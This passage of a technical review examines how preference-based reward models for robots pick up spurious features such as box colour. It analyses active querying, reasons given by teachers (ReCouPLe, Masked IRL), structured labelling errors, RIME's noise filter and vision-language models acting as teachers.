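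Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, demonstrate the problem in image classification. If a misleading feature nearly always matches the real one, the classifier is confidently wrong about a large share of the exceptions. A program that requests labels for the images the classifier is least certain about will then tend to skip those exceptions.

One method for choosing which images to label uses information about where each image came from. The program averages the classifier's uncertainty over all the images from each source, then requests labels from the source with the highest average. The test used 4,000 coloured pictures of digits from four sources. In 10% of the pictures, the usual link between colour and label was broken, and all of these came from a single source. The aim was 70% accuracy on the group of images that the classifier handled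 worst.

| How the program chose images | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| From the most uncertain source | 106 |
| Equally from all four sources | 360 |
| The most uncertain individual images | 736 |
| At random | Never reached 70% |

The advantage shrank when each source contained both ordinary images and exceptions. For a robot, the source could be the household where each recording was made, which would help if one family owned blue boxes.

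Another remedy is to increase the learner's uncertainty about some features before choosing comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot starts with demonstrations in which a person paid little attention to some relevant features. It discards what it learned about those features and assumes that features judged irrelevant have weights near zero. It then chooses comparisons by information gain, which favours those that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, behaviour chosen using the learned reward scored 13% higher after five comparisons than with standard active learning, and 11% higher after ten. The method depends on correctly identifying which features were neglected and which are irrelevant.

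Active selection can also help without new labels. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained policies on stored data that already included rewards. Training more often on steps where the estimates were uncertain overcame misleading cues faster than sampling all steps evenly. This works only if the stored data include some steps that contradict the cue.

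### When no recording contains the exception

If both rules rank all the recordings in the same order, as they do with A and D, no comparison between those recordings can tell the rules apart. Telling them apart then requires new data or outside knowledge.

Robot datasets often lack this contrast because researchers filter out failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that better uncertainty estimates can't make up for the missing failures, because it is very hard to calibrate how often a reward model that has learned only from successes will score bad behaviour highly. They tested a reward model that uses GPT-5 to score robot videos. Written descriptions of typical failures barely improved its agreement with people. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for those failures improved it by about 10% on the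 hardest tasks.

Editing existing recordings can supply some of the missing contrasts. In *PRIMT* (2025), a language model makes a small change to a preferred recording, such as adding a brief hesitation before the robot grasps a cube, and leaves the other steps unchanged. The difference in preference must then come from that change. *CHOP* (2026) rotates a navigation robot's recorded path to the left and right, and people choose between paths drawn over the same camera image, so a wall colour or a shadow can't by itself correlate with the preferred path.

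A tie can be just as useful, because if two recordings differ only in colour and the teacher rates them equal, colour alone can't matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies this to text by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie, which discourages the reward model from rewarding bullet points regardless of content. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the ties that most reduce reliance on misleading features, but it chooses from a fixed pool, which must already contain the right ties.

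Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, create the whole scene. Their program draws several possible reward functions from its current belief and computes a good path for each. It then searches for a layout of the surroundings in which two of these paths would give the most informative comparison. In a study with 25 people, each answered six comparisons per task and method. The table gives the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards:

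| Method | Carrying a cup over a table | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random behaviour in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best policy | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's advantage over random surroundings was not statistically significant in the table task. CRED also needs a simulator and a list of features chosen in advance, and it can change only the parts of the scene that its designers made adjustable.

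## Asking the teacher for a reason

A person who prefers the large red box to the small blue one could add "because it is larger". That reason might replace the missing comparison between a large blue box and a small red one, so nobody would have to find that comparison in a dataset or build it in a simulator.

### Naming the features that matter

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected this extra information using a list of features. For each pair of items, the teacher picks the better one, says which is better on each feature, and describes in words which features mattered for the choice.

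The reward model adds up one weighted score per feature. Training gives equal weight to the usual loss on whole items and to a matching loss on the scores of single features. If the teacher's description doesn't mention a feature, the program treats it as irrelevant, as a listener would in conversation. It then creates more training data by swapping that feature's values between the two items and keeping the teacher's answer.

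In the box example, the teacher prefers a large red box to a small blue one and gives size as the reason. Swapping the colours gives a second comparison, in which the large blue box is preferred to the small red one. A linear reward model scores the preferred box higher by the size weight plus the colour weight in the original pair, and by the size weight minus the colour weight in the swapped pair. For any size weight, the total loss over both pairs is lowest when the colour weight is 0.

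Peng and colleagues tested the method on a task about choosing mushrooms with six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Either one, three or all six affected the true reward. If the teacher leaves k features unmentioned, the program can swap any combination of them, which gives up to 2ᵏ − 1 new comparisons. One answer yields up to 31 extra comparisons when a single feature matters, seven when three matter, and none when all six do. The results, which the paper only plots, fit these counts. With a simulated teacher, the full method learned fastest in all three cases, with the largest lead when only one feature mattered.

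The mushrooms in each comparison were random, so irrelevant features were misleading only by chance. The experiment shows that reasons reduce the number of comparisons needed when irrelevant features are independent, but it doesn't test correlated features.

In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, the full method again learned the best rewards. People who compared the mushrooms on every feature took longer than people who only compared whole mushrooms. People who did both and also described the relevant features did not take significantly longer, even though they had the most to do. Groups of 12 are probably too small to measure the extra effort.

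The method needs a hand-made list of features whose values a program can swap. A camera image, for example, has no separate entry for the size of a box. Free-form descriptions also have to be matched to the listed features. In a flight-booking task with eight features, Peng and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to match descriptions written by real people, and their method still learned faster than learning from ordinary comparisons.

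### Splitting a segment along the reason

In ReCouPLe, a method from Hwang and colleagues, who devised the box example, the teacher gives the reason as an ordinary sentence, so the list isn't needed. A pretrained language model, T5, converts the sentence into a series of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. T5 stays fixed during training.

The vector θ is the embedding of the task description, ψ is the embedding of the reason, and φ represents the segment. All three have the same length. A trainable network, the encoder, produces φ by combining its outputs for the segment's steps. The segment's reward is the inner product φ · θ.

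ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = [(φ · ψ) / ‖ψ‖²] ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. Training should make the first part explain the teacher's choice and prevent the second from doing so. It combines three kinds of loss:

1. The reason loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed with r∥ alone.
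2. The consistency loss limits the difference in r⊥ between the two segments, and comes in two variants. The equality variant penalises (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))². The inequality variant only pushes the preferred segment's lead in r∥ above its lead in r⊥, and adds the usual loss on the total reward.
3. The ratio regulariser penalises r∥ when its share of the reward's magnitude, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|), exceeds a limit α. Without it, the whole reward could collapse into the part along the reason.

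A two-dimensional example shows the split. Let the task be θ = (1, 0) and the reason ψ = (4, 3), so ‖ψ‖² = 25. The teacher prefers segment A, with φ = (5, 0), to segment B, with φ = (1, 2). For A, φ · ψ = 20, so the part of φ along the reason is 20/25 × (4, 3) = (3.2, 2.4).

| | Segment A | Segment B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part along the reason | (3.2, 2.4) | (1.6, 1.2) | |
| Remainder | (1.8, −2.4) | (−0.6, 0.8) | |
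| Total reward | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward along the reason, r∥ | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Reward from the remainder, r⊥ | 1.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

An ordinary reward model would learn little more from this pair, because a total lead of 4 gives a loss of only 0.018. But the stated reason accounts for only 1.6 of that lead, which gives a reason loss of 0.18. The remaining 2.4 gives an equality penalty of 2.4² = 5.76. In the inequality variant, the loss for having the two leads in the wrong order is ln(1 + exp(2.4 − 1.6)) ≈ 1.17. If α were 0.7, segment A would incur no ratio penalty, since its share is 0.64, and segment B would incur a small one, since its share is 0.73.

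### Why the reason needs a second task

The encoder learns what the direction for "the cube is larger" represents from the comparisons alone, and nothing in these losses ties that direction to size. If every large box is red, the encoder can move a segment along the direction whenever the robot handles something red. This satisfies the reason loss and both consistency losses as well as measuring size would.

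A second task can break the tie if the same reason goes with a different colour there. Hwang and colleagues built four such tasks in ManiSkill, a robot simulator, where an arm must handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. An encoder that puts redness along the reason's direction in every task would get half of them wrong. An encoder could still learn "red when picking, blue when placing", but size is a simpler rule that works in all four tasks.

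The paper reports no results for ReCouPLe trained on a single task, so its experiments don't cover the original box example. The swapping method of Peng and colleagues would handle that example, because their list has separate entries for size and colour.

### Swapping the colours

At test time, the large cubes in ManiSkill have the colour that the small ones had in training. The state is either a list of numbers, including each cube's size and colour, or a camera image. Hwang and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons per task with numerical states and 500 with images.

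They compared ReCouPLe with ordinary reward models trained on one task at a time or on all tasks together. Another baseline adapts Peng and colleagues' feature comparisons to sentences. It trains a separate score for the reason, φ · ψ, but doesn't split the reward. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred segment higher after the colour swap, averaged over three runs. The last two columns also average over the four tasks.

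| Reward model | Two tasks, numbers: picking | Two tasks, numbers: placing | Four tasks, numbers | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one task at a time | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.806 | 0.323 |
| Ordinary, tasks together | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.705 |
| Separate score for the reason | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.889 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.878 | 0.985 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.819 | 0.985 |

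With the original colours, almost every accuracy in the numerical version was at least 0.94, so the usual check would have missed these differences.

The evidence for ReCouPLe is strongest with images, where colour is easier to extract than size. In the pulling task, the ordinary single-task model was right only 5.3% of the time after the swap, so it must have relied almost entirely on colour. Training the ordinary model on all four tasks together, still without reasons, more than doubled its average accuracy because the colour cues conflict across tasks. Adding reasons closed most of the remaining gap.

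With numerical states and four tasks, the equality variant beat the ordinary model by only 1.5 percentage points, and the inequality variant did worse than both. The abstract's claim of up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy matches the first column, where 0.820 / 0.540 ≈ 1.5. Compared with an ordinary model trained on the same two tasks, the factor is 1.4. Ratios of accuracies are hard to interpret because guessing already gives 0.5.

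Without the consistency loss, average accuracy on the four numerical tasks fell from 0.878 to 0.745, well below that of the ordinary model that ignored the reasons. Evidently, a model can learn to explain the choice by the teacher's reason and still explain it by colour as well.

Adding more comparisons did not make up for a lack of reasons. On the picking task, the ordinary model trained on both tasks reached 0.693 with 2,000 comparisons per task, while the equality variant reached 0.733 with 200 and 0.913 with 2,000. Giving reasons for only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons resulted in 0.783.

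Hwang and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train policies from stored recordings, but the paper reports the success rates only in plots. In the colour-swapped tasks, both variants produced more successful policies than the other reward models. These policies also outperformed direct imitation of the recordings, so the learned rewards contributed something. The advantage was clearest in picking and pulling, although the equality variant had ranked slightly fewer pulling comparisons correctly than the ordinary four-task model (0.860 against 0.907).

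### Carrying reasons over to a new task

Reasons such as "lifts puck cleanly" apply to many tasks, so a reward model might reuse them in a task it has no comparisons for. To test this, Hwang and colleagues trained on three Meta-World tasks and held out a fourth, in which a robot arm picks up a puck and places it on a goal. The training tasks were pushing the puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it past a wall.

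| Reward model | Push | Push past a wall | Pick and place past a wall | Pick and place (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tasks together | 0.873 | 0.893 | 0.577 | 0.547 |
| Separate score for the reason | 0.870 | 0.900 | 0.647 | 0.553 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.650 | 0.663 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.893 | 0.823 | 0.657 | 0.627 |

On the new task, the ordinary model was barely better than guessing and ReCouPLe was moderately better. The test set had only 100 comparisons per task, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about five percentage points. None of the models learned the picking task in the training set well either, so they had little to transfer.

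The abstract's claim of twice the policy performance applies to this new task and is based on a plot of three runs. An appendix reports a correlation of 0.924 between reward accuracy and policy success in these experiments, but doesn't give the number of data points. Hwang and colleagues conclude that accuracy after a shift reliably detects whether a model has found the causal feature. That is plausible only if the shift breaks the spurious correlation the model might have learned instead.

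In another Meta-World experiment, the cue was the background colour. It was blue for good segments and grey for bad ones when the robot pushed a puck, and the other way round when it pushed the puck past a wall. After the colours were swapped, the ordinary model trained on both tasks had accuracies of 0.367 and 0.227. The equality variant scored 0.713 and 0.760, and the inequality variant 0.793 and 0.900.

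The inequality variant probably did better here because the reasons varied. When two segments differ in several ways that matter, forcing everything except the stated reason to be equal also removes real differences.

### Reasons that cannot be wrong

A program supplied all the preferences and reasons in these experiments. In ManiSkill, it attached the sentence "the cube is larger" to every comparison. Repeating that sentence gives no more information than a single instruction from the engineer that size matters, which probably explains why a quarter of the reasons worked nearly as well as all of them. The task description already mentioned the larger cube, so ReCouPLe's advantage there came from how it used the information.

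In Meta-World, the true reward is a sum of parts such as grip and distance to the goal. The program calculated how much each part contributed to the preferred segment's lead, then drew a reason with probability

P(reason j) = exp(Δⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Δₖ)

where Δⱼ is the lead from part j. If three parts contributed 2, 1 and 0, the program would cite them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This imitates a person who usually names the main reason but sometimes a minor one. It never cites the background colour or anything else outside the true reward.

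The results therefore show how much a reward model can improve when given reasons that are correct or nearly correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy and costly to collect.

A false reason could be worse than no reason. Suppose a person prefers a segment because the robot moved faster, but writes that it moved more smoothly, when the two segments were equally smooth. The reason loss trains the encoder to separate the segments along the smoothness direction. If the encoder represents speed elsewhere, the equality penalty discourages a difference in speed, which was the actual cause of the preference. An ordinary reward model could have learned about speed from the same preference.

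### Do people know why they chose?

Psychologists have long doubted that people know the reasons for their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences between the stockings that didn't exist. A stated reason should expose the influence of an irrelevant feature like position, but in this experiment the stated reasons concealed it.

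Wu tested 50 people who were comparing two answers from an AI system. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. A fluent reason is therefore weak evidence about what caused a choice.

The finding may not carry over fully to robots. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the choices were probably close. A person would more easily notice a swap between a large box and a small one. The finding also doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary reasons are false, since nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling.

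Language models aren't an obvious replacement. When Wu told fifteen of them that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected, nine almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in their context. When that reasoning was removed, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that stated reasons can be accurate. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine listed attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported ones. The average correlation per person was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

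People who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy guessed the weights less accurately than the participants who had made the choices. The participants therefore knew something about their own choices that an observer couldn't infer just by seeing them. But participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would be accurate.

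The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, listed the attributes, and asked for an overall account of 100 choices. ReCouPLe relies on a free-form sentence about a single choice. The study therefore gives more support to a list like the one for mushrooms, perhaps with one question at the end of a session.

### Do different reasons point in different directions?

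ReCouPLe also depends on the geometry of T5's embeddings. If "the cube is larger" and "the cube is red" had nearly the same embedding, a split along either one would hardly separate size from colour. The cosine c of the angle between the two embeddings measures their overlap, and is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point in the same direction. At c = 0.9, a segment that moves one unit along the colour direction also moves 0.9 units along the size direction.

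Training can partly compensate for similar reason embeddings by adjusting where the encoder places each segment. Moving a segment one unit along the size direction without moving it along the colour direction takes a vector of length 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This length is 1 when the directions are perpendicular, 2.3 at c = 0.9 and 7.1 at c = 0.99. The separation is therefore harder to learn when the embeddings are similar, but impossible only when their directions are identical.

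The task description matters as well. Substituting the projection into the reward gives

r∥ = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖²

If the embeddings of the reason and the task are perpendicular, ψ · θ is 0, and the reason can't explain any preference. If ψ · θ is positive in one task and negative in another, more of what the reason describes raises the reward in the first and lowers it in the second, so sharing the reason between tasks would do harm. In ManiSkill, the reason and the task descriptions all mention a larger cube, which probably avoids both problems.

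Hwang and colleagues don't report the angles. Their closest test replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked". With the paraphrases, the equality variant's accuracy after the colour swap rose from 0.820 to 0.867 in picking and from 0.940 to 0.967 in placing. This shows that the method works with different wordings of one reason, but not that it can distinguish between different reasons. To test that, one could give size as the reason in some comparisons and colour in others, then check whether each direction responds only to its own feature.

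### Turning words into a mask

Other recent methods use a language model to decide which inputs matter, so they don't depend on the geometry of sentences. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, a different group from the one behind ReCouPLe, taught a robot arm to carry a mug past a person and a laptop. Their reward model learns from demonstrations accompanied by instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model marks each of 19 inputs as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0), and training adds the penalty

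λ · Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(state with noise added to input j) − r(state)|

The reward must therefore stay the same when an irrelevant input changes. In a linear reward model, changing input j alters the reward in proportion to its weight, so penalising that change is L1 regularisation applied only to the inputs marked irrelevant. The penalty would work on the red and blue boxes even with a single task, if colour is a separate input. The experiments used demonstrations rather than comparisons, but the penalty doesn't depend on which is used.

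The quality of the mask depends on how clear the instruction is. With clear instructions, the language model found all the relevant inputs, and 79% of those it marked as relevant were. With ambiguous ones such as "Stay away", it found 91% of the relevant inputs, and only 53% of those it marked were relevant. That share rose to 71% when the model first worked out what the instruction meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. When the mask contained errors, the penalty worked better than deleting the inputs marked irrelevant, because the reward model could still use an input that had been wrongly marked irrelevant.

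On a physical robot arm, the reward learned with these masks led to better paths than one that received the instruction only as an input. The shortfall from the best available path was 45% smaller, and 59% smaller with perfect masks.

A person can also correct the list of features while watching the robot. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model responds to a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding a feature for the laptop, widening it to all electronics and removing features that no longer seem relevant. In a user study, twelve people typed corrections, and the rewards learned from them stayed accurate over five rounds. Accuracy declined with methods that only added or only removed features, as irrelevant features accumulated.

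The researchers assigned the preferences in that study, and participants could see the path the robot was supposed to take. Participants in the mushroom study were likewise given the reward function they applied. Neither study tested whether people can explain their own preferences. Such preferences could also be harder for the language model, because it relies on common sense, which the robot study found to be unreliable for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone wanted the red box for its colour, a mask based on common sense might remove the one feature that mattered.

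*GIFT* (2026) relies on the language model even more. The person gives no reason, so the model infers one by comparing the robot's default movement with the movement the person preferred. The inferred reason adds common sense but no new information from the person.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, before each comparison, the robot names the features it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on them. The learning algorithm then treats the answer as depending only on those features, so it doesn't need an explanation afterwards. This avoids reasons invented after the choice, but assumes that people can ignore everything else. If someone asked to judge only size still leans towards the red box because of its colour, the algorithm will attribute the effect of colour to size.

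## Teachers whose mistakes depend on what they see

If a teacher leans towards red boxes, the colours in a comparison affect whether the answer is wrong. Most tests of label noise use a simpler teacher, such as Mistake in B-Pref, which reverses every answer with the same probability ε. These random errors weaken the evidence about the task but don't make it misleading. They shrink the correlation between any feature and the answers by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so at 20% errors a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and a correlation of 0 stays 0. Measuring a weak correlation as well as without errors takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times at 10% errors and 25 times at 40%.

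Errors that depend on colour can do more damage at the same overall rate. Suppose the large box is red in half of the pairs and the small box is red in the other half, so colour is independent of size. Two teachers try to pick the large box, and each gets 20% of the answers wrong:

| | Random errors | Errors that favour red |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers when the large box is red | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong answers when the small box is red | 20% | 35% |
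| Pairs in which the teacher picks the red box | 50% | 65% |
| Best-fitting weight on size | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| Best-fitting weight on colour | 0 | 1.16 |

The second teacher has made an independent distractor correlated, and further answers only make the estimate of 1.16 more precise. The reward model scores a large blue box 1.78 − 1.16 = 0.62 higher than a small red one. If the boxes differed only half as much in size, it would score the smaller red box higher.

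A teacher could also make more mistakes when the two colours differ, but favour red and blue equally often. These errors depend on colour but leave it uncorrelated with the answers, because errors create a correlation only if they favour one colour.

### An error rate for every pair

Li and colleagues let the error rate vary from pair to pair. If N(A, B) is the probability that the teacher reverses the correct answer for segments A and B, then

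P_noisy(A preferred to B) = P_true(A preferred to B) · [1 − N(A, B)] + P_true(B preferred to A) · N(A, B)

A constant N gives random errors. In the experiments, the underlying teacher always picks the segment with the higher true return, so the noisy teacher is wrong with probability N. Li and colleagues assume that N doesn't depend on which segment comes first. They define several types of error:

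- **Similar segments:** The teacher confuses segments that are close together. One suggested formula is N = min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between them. The program measures distance either on the raw states and actions or after a neural network has compressed each segment into a shorter list of numbers.
- **Feature magnitude:** The teacher errs when the segments differ a lot in the size of some chosen feature, such as the torques in the robot's joints.
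- **Small margin:** The teacher errs on pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores.
- **Hybrid:** The program ranks pairs by α times a similarity or magnitude score plus (1 − α) times a small-margin score.
- **Adversarial:** The program reverses the answers whose reversal the reward model would find most believable. This requires the true answers, so no real teacher could do it.
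- **Model as teacher:** A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, makes the comparisons and its own mistakes.

The program usually controls the error rate by setting a threshold instead of drawing errors at random. At a rate of 10%, the small-margin teacher gets the closest 10% of pairs wrong and all the others right. This is harsher than ordinary confusion, because a person who can't tell two segments apart would still be right half the time. More comparisons of such pairs don't help, because every answer about them is wrong.

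Small-margin errors could be especially harmful with a correlated distractor. The earlier reward model gives size and colour a weight of 2 each, so it scores a large blue box and a small red one equally. If such conflicting pairs make up 100 of 1,000 comparisons, a small-margin teacher with a 10% error rate gets exactly those 100 wrong. The teacher then prefers the red box in all 1,000 comparisons and the large box in only 900.

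### A problem in the magnitude formula

For magnitude errors, the paper gives

N(A, B) = σ(β · ln(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), β is a scaling constant and Δ is the average size of the feature in A minus its average size in B. With β = 1 and Δ = 3, the teacher reverses the answer with probability 0.8. Swapping the two segments changes Δ to −3 and the probability to 0.2. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so they are equal only when Δ is 0. This contradicts the assumption that the order doesn't matter.

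If the program presents the segments in random order, the formula gives every pair an average error rate of 50%, whatever the torques, which would make the answers worthless. Li and colleagues also cap the number of reversals per batch, which must bring the rate down to the intended 10% to 40%, but they don't explain which reversals the cap keeps. If it kept a random selection, magnitude errors would affect the reward model in the same way as random errors, because the order of the segments makes no difference to the model. If it kept those with the highest N, the errors would fall on pairs with large differences in torque, as the paper's text describes. The second reading seems more likely, because the two kinds of error had clearly different effects in some tasks.

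### How RIME filters answers

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added a filter for wrong answers to PEBBLE. The filter relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. An answer that the reward model finds very unlikely is therefore probably a mistake. The measure is the KL divergence between answer and prediction, which for a definite answer is the usual loss, −ln P(answer). RIME handles each answer according to its loss:

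1. If the loss is below a lower threshold, the reward model trains on the answer.
2. If the loss is above 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.9, which means the reward model gives the answer less than one chance in a thousand, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the result.
3. If the loss lies in between, RIME leaves the answer out of that update.

The lower threshold is −ln ρ + ρ/2 + b · s, where ρ is the largest loss among the answers used in the previous update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and b falls from 3 to 1 during training. The first two terms are approximately the lowest loss a wrong answer can have if every correct answer has a loss of at most ρ. In that case, the model gives correct answers a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a wrong answer has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ). For ρ = 0.1, the first two terms add up to 2.35. The third term makes the filter more lenient early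 in training, when the reward model is less reliable. With ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.85 to 2.85.

RIME also trains the reward model on PEBBLE's exploration reward before the first query, so the filter doesn't start with random predictions.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with random errors at five rates from 10% to 30%. Averaged over these rates, RIME had a higher return than PEBBLE in Walker (838 against 692) and Quadruped (416 against 209), and it succeeded at pressing a button 86% of the time, against 50% for PEBBLE. In Cheetah, their returns were almost the same (602 for RIME and 605 for PEBBLE).

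This filter can miss wrong answers when the reward model gives the two segments similar scores. If the model scores the better segment only 0.2 higher, the correct answer has a loss of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.80, both far below the threshold. With a difference of 4, the wrong answer would have a loss of 4.02 and be easy to catch.

The filter could also remove correct answers. A reward model that relies entirely on colour, with a weight of 4, assigns a loss of 4.02 to the correct answer that a large blue box beats a small red one. RIME would leave that answer out, even though such answers could correct the model. Neither Cheng's experiments nor Li's include distractors, so this is only a prediction.

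### Which errors did the most damage

Li and colleagues ran RIME on the three walking and running tasks and on three Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm presses a button, sweeps an object into a hole or hammers. Each type of error occurred at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per setting. The table shows the average final return at 10% errors and then at 30%:

| Type of error | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
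|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 848 → 363 | 652 → 473 | 575 → 313 |
| Similar segments (raw) | 777 → 517 | 585 → 381 | 443 → 214 |
| Similar segments (compressed) | 884 → 663 | 601 → 369 | 402 → 230 |
| Feature magnitude | 905 → 625 | 642 → 440 | 568 → 216 |
| Small margin | 918 → 498 | 550 → 182 | 460 → 195 |
| Raw similarity and small margin | 762 → 369 | 562 → 295 | 326 → 156 |
| Compressed similarity and small margin | 829 → 267 | 569 → 433 | 523 → 150 |
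| Magnitude and small margin | 728 → 338 | 522 → 403 | 478 → 130 |
| Adversarial | 898 → 550 | 565 → 408 | 508 → 85 |

Over all four rates, the eight structured types gave a lower average return than random errors in 30 of 32 cases in Cheetah and 24 of 32 in Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 in Walker. In the arm tasks, the structured types did worse in 49 of 60 cases.

These counts make the pattern look more certain than it is. All eight types at a given rate share the same five baseline runs, so if those runs happened to score high, all eight would look harmful. The runs also vary a lot. In Quadruped at 10% errors, the largest gap is 249 points (575 against 326), with a standard error of about 145. Some results are still clear, such as Cheetah at 40% errors, where agents averaged 309 with random errors and 2 with small-margin errors.

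The hybrid of magnitude and small margin also had an advantage in causing errors that do damage, because Li and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the "optimum" one, presumably the most damaging, for each task and error rate.

Magnitude errors were often easier to handle than random ones. This was true in Walker at every rate and in all three arm tasks at 20% and 40%. At 40% errors, the button-pressing return was 2,907 with magnitude errors and 1,238 with random ones. Cheetah was an exception at 40%, where the return was 114 with magnitude errors and 309 with random ones. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME treats high torque as a sign of a wrong answer. But the filter uses only the loss, so a simpler explanation is that segments with very different torques also tend to have very different returns, which makes the right answer obvious and gives a wrong answer a high loss.

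### Does filtering make things worse?

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which filters answers. In their abstract, they claim that an unfiltered method can outperform RIME in the majority of settings. For the walking and running tasks, they report that RIME was "not consistently the best" in 94% of cases in Cheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in Quadruped. The figures are lower when calculated from the averages in their tables. Of the 32 settings per task, another method had a higher return than RIME in 26 for Cheetah (81%), 16 for Walker (50%) and 9 for Quadruped (28%).

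Being the best of four is also a demanding standard, since four equally good methods would each miss it 75% of the time. A comparison with PEBBLE alone, the algorithm RIME extends, is fairer. These counts come from the same tables and include random errors:

| Task | Settings in which RIME beat PEBBLE |
|---|---|
| Cheetah | 13 of 32 |
| Walker | 21 of 32 |
| Quadruped | 28 of 32 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 19 of 20 |
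| Hammering | 13 of 20 |
| Pressing a button | 19 of 20 |

So the filter usually helped, even with structured errors. Most of the evidence against it comes from Cheetah, where RIME had no real advantage with random errors either. Still, some of the losses there are consistent with small-margin errors escaping the filter. At 30% small-margin errors, RIME's return was 182 and PEBBLE's was 322. When the errors also depended on raw similarity, RIME's return was 295 and PEBBLE's was 514.

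SURF often did worst of the four in Cheetah. Li and colleagues think this is because its reward model labels extra pairs, which multiplies the teacher's mistakes.

### Vision-language models as teachers

Li and colleagues then replaced the simulated teacher with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a vision-language model. The model describes two images, compares them with the goal and picks one, and the program discards the pair if the model's answer is uncertain. The two tasks were keeping a pole upright on a cart and moving a ball into a goal with a robot arm. For comparison, other agents learned from labels with random errors at the same rate.

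| Task and model size (billions of weights) | Wrong answers | Return, model as teacher | Return, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 7 | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole, 32 | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole, 72 | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Ball, 7 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Ball, 32 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Ball, 72 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The first row is the best evidence that these errors aren't random. Answers with 45.8% random errors contain almost no information, and the agent trained on them failed completely. The smallest model made as many mistakes, but the agent trained on its answers did far better, so the model's correct answers must have been concentrated on the comparisons that mattered. Li and colleagues report that most of the model's mistakes involved similar images, such as poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions.

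The other rows don't show a consistent difference, and the two larger models had only one run each. The paper uses examples to illustrate the link between errors and image similarity, but doesn't measure how the error rate changes with the distance between images.

One mistake in the ball task is closer to distraction. The ball was already in the goal, but the model judged it to be out of view and preferred the other image. If this happened regularly, the answers would favour images in which the ball is easy to see. A reward model could then learn to reward keeping the ball visible, which might mean keeping it out of the goal.

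### How closely do these errors resemble human ones?

The overall error rates are plausible. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts disagreement between human labellers at around 25%, a figure from work on language models. Two people who each make independent errors 15% of the time would disagree about that often. The paper's method scores behaviour by its similarity to the whole set of preferred segments, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. It would probably not remove a consistent preference for red, because the preferred set would then contain more red boxes.

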